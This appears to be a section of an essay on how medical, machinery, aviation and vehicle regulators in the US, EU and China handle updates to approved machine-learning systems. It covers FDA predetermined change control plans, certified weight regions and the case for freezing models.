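A developer with a sound assurance case for an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it, because regulators usually approve one version of a product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. This approach suits hardware such as a pacemaker lead better than a network its maker intends to retrain. Some regulators now approve certain changes in advance, and the FDA has the most developed scheme.

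### Change plans for medical devices

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow an authorised predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with the device. FDA issued the current edition of its nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The December 2024 edition divides a plan into three parts.

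The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it will release updates, whether every device will get the same update, and whether a person or a program will implement it.

The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release, and it sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, so small losses can't build up unnoticed over many updates. If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The manufacturer may test again only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting needs care because a bad model with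 a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms without losing much sensitivity | A claim that the device can predict instability before it begins |
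| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the strictest example, the ventilator, the plan listed the change, but the manufacturer couldn't follow the agreed test method, so the plan no longer permitted it. Selling a device after departing from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

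A plan can't change a device's intended use, and it should generally not change the patients and conditions the device is approved for. Within those limits, it can allow a small loss in performance. In the alarm example, sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the device detects) may fall by a fixed margin below that of the original device. FDA doesn't specify the numbers. If the original detects 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points, a new version must have a true sensitivity above 88%. If it also detects 90% in testing, the test needs about 610 unstable patients to show this with 95% confidence.

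### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. Those two figures add up to 50, so the studies can't all be counting in the same way. Inconsistent records may be part of the reason. In the radiology study, FDA's database and the individual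 device's summary disagreed for 9 of 34 devices. Even at the highest of these shares, only about one device in six had a plan.

The existing plans mostly concern ordinary retraining by engineers. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, used its plan to update the program. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, no patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the manufacturer checked that no subgroup did worse than before. The model was locked, meaning its weights stayed fixed between releases.

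The FDA is also willing to consider plans for automatic updates, in which a program changes the model without human review of the result. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". There is little sign of devices that update this way. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were locked, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, still describes them as generally locked.

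*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the Chinese regulator, by contrast, does not allow a device to learn while in use. Manufacturers can retrain a model between releases, and if only the training data changed, they don't need a new review unless performance differs significantly from the registered version. "Significantly" means statistically significant, so the need for a review depends partly on the size of the test. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is not significant with 100 test cases for each version, but it is with 1,000. A large improvement would also trigger a review.

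### A device confined to a proved region

A safe weight region gives regulators a very precise boundary for automatic updates. Suppose the intensive-care alarm adapts to each hospital by adjusting the last layer of its network. The original network detects 95% of unstable episodes, and the plan requires at least 90%. Before approval, the manufacturer finds a box of permitted weights and tests it on 2,000 fresh unstable episodes. Interval bounds show that every network in the box detects at least 94% of them. The Hoeffding margin for 99% confidence is 3.4 points, so every permitted network should detect at least 90.6% of such episodes.

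This approach would fit FDA's three parts. The description of modifications would give the allowed range of each weight, and the protocol would contain the program that clips every update to keep the weights within those ranges. The proof would be most useful in the impact assessment, because a manufacturer can't test every possible sequence of future updates.

Several things would still be missing:

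- An alarm that never stops sounding detects every episode. The manufacturer would also have to cap false alarms. No region can guarantee an improvement, since it contains the original weights, so any claim that an update made the device better needs its own test.
- The floor is an average. If 5% of the episodes involve children, the device could miss every one of them and still meet it. A separate certificate based on those 100 episodes would need a margin of 15 points.
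- The certificate applies to patients like those in the sample. But the reason for adapting to a hospital is that its patients are different.
- The proof assumes that the clipping program works, so that program needs its own tests.
- FDA recommends telling users how well the current version performs. Each hospital would have its own version, and the manufacturer could promise the floor to all of them but would have to measure the rest.

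The FDA advises applicants to submit test data, performance measures and statistical plans, so a proof would probably support an application but not replace the tests. It could also make a regulator more willing to accept updates between tests, because the regulator would know the worst permitted result for the kind of patient sampled.

Apple's plan for its irregular heart rhythm software used similar language. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* quotes FDA's description of a list of changes that defined "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms. But that region was a list of software modifications with supporting tests, not a proved set of weights.

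### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers systems that keep learning. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

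Changes to a learning system and its performance are exempt if the provider fixed them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A region with a certified floor would seem to qualify, since it defines both the permitted weights and their minimum performance. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, so it is unclear whether "We will retrain every three months on new data" would be enough or whether the provider would need something closer to a table of limits for every weight.

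Nobody has yet had to determine what counts as a change fixed in advance, because the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards could also have clarified which changes count as fixed in advance.

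The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one of the ways AI in a product can count as high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation, convenience or better performance don't qualify. The warehouse robot's network for detecting people clearly has a safety function, but its route planner may not, even though an update to the planner could send the robot through a busier aisle.

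Article 15(4) of the Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if nurses examine only the patients for whom the alarm sounds, the patients it misses are recorded as stable, and the network learns not to sound the alarm in such cases. Providers must reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back in this way and take measures against any loops that remain. A proved region would limit the damage, because the network could never fall below its floor on the old kind of patient. But the network would still learn from the false records within that region, so the manufacturer should also have someone check a random sample of patients for whom the alarm did not sound.

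Medical devices in the EU must also meet a separate medical device regulation, which has no equivalent exemption. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* outlines a proposal to add change control plans to that regulation. These would cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when applying, which the paper describes as a serious limit for innovative devices.

Industrial robots come under the EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it addresses learning more directly than the AI Act does. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its settings or rules, even while learning, in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A proved region is one way to show that a learning component meets this requirement. The developer would still have to connect the proved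 property to the hazard, as the braking proof does for the warehouse robot. A certificate for average accuracy would not be enough.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have concentrated on networks that stay frozen after training. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained offline, before they enter service. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 or ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025 and, like the European guidance, dealt with offline training.

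*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, takes the same approach. According to the report, engineers would typically update such a network after approval by collecting data in service, training a new static model offline and replacing the old one. Each replacement needs its own evidence because it is a new model.

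A proof would count as evidence here. Agogino and colleagues list formal methods as a relevant kind of evidence, and DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, has had a supplement since 2011 that lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. But Agogino and colleagues don't say how much evidence a component of a given importance would need, so it isn't clear how many tests a proof about a network could replace.

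A developer could use a safe region to show in advance that a replacement model will satisfy property 3 of ACAS Xu. The developer would still need separate evidence that the whole system keeps aircraft apart, and would have to renew the evidence about the data if the new training data came from other kinds of airspace.

If each aircraft adjusted its own weights in flight, two that met could also be running different networks, both inside the permitted region. The proof covers each network separately, but whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on how the networks' advice combines. One aircraft might turn left where the original network would have turned right, and both turns could satisfy property 3. A useful proof would have to cover every pair of permitted networks in every encounter, which is far more than has been proved with the region methods.

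### Road vehicles

Vehicle regulators have dealt with software updates for longer, because cars already receive them over the air. UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and many other countries apply, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the manufacturer records which vehicles it suits and whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

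These rules suit a fleet that gets a new version a few times a year. They would be harder to apply to a car that changed its own weights after every journey, because the regulation relies on identifying the approved software. In principle, an authority could approve a region of weights and treat any weights inside it as the same version. The car would then have to show that its weights were still inside the region, which is a simple comparison. But investigators would also need a copy of the exact weights at the time of any crash.

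The newest international rules put more weight on the manufacturer's own safety argument. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation for automated driving systems. Under the draft, the manufacturer presents a safety case and monitors its vehicles in service, and auditors examine how it manages safety. A region proof could be part of the safety case. But it lacks a usable property for camera images, so it would probably cover either an average over recorded scenes or a simpler component, such as one that limits speed based on measured distance. Monitoring in service could test the assumptions that the proof doesn't cover.

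The US has no approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the safety regulator can require a recall if it finds a defect. A proof there would mainly help a manufacturer decide whether to release an update, or defend that decision afterwards.

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to cars and aircraft only through the separate laws for those sectors, so the Act doesn't settle what can change after approval in either industry.

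### Should approved models stay frozen?

Freezing a model after approval means that people use the same version the regulator examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that a device that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same input, so investigators can reproduce a failure, and a doctor's experience of where the device goes wrong remains useful. If the model changes overnight, the doctor may allow for a weakness it no longer has and trust it where it has become worse. The results on forgetting support this caution.

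One argument against freezing a model at approval is that the model may already be wrong. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures show that faults surface after approval, but not that further learning would have fixed them, since some faults, such as crashes, need a software repair rather than more training data.

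Frozen models can also lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. *AEGIS* notes that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of re-approval often lead manufacturers in the EU to sell devices with static models, even when an adaptive model could follow changes in patients and practice.

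Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to approve a fix. Suppose a program that reads scans misses 200 tumours a year because of a known fault, and reviewing the retrained version takes six months. The program would miss 100 tumours during the review. Skipping the review would be better only if the retrained version caused, on average, fewer than 100 new misses before someone noticed and withdrew it, which depends on how well it is monitored. The same lack of reporting that lets a frozen model decline unnoticed would also hide a bad update, and the radiology study found no public plan summary that described continuous monitoring or set a level of decline that would trigger retraining.

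Freezing the model between reviewed releases, with a plan agreed in advance, avoids most of the delay and keeps a known version in use. This seems the better choice for now in medicine and aviation, because errors there can kill and the methods for proving updates safe work only on small networks or narrow properties. Learning on the device is easier to justify when the permitted changes are small, a proof covers the dangerous cases, and conditions change too quickly for engineers to keep up. Operators can also restrict the use of a frozen model with a known fault while the fix is under review. The hospital can have a radiologist read the affected scans, and the warehouse can slow its robot down at night.
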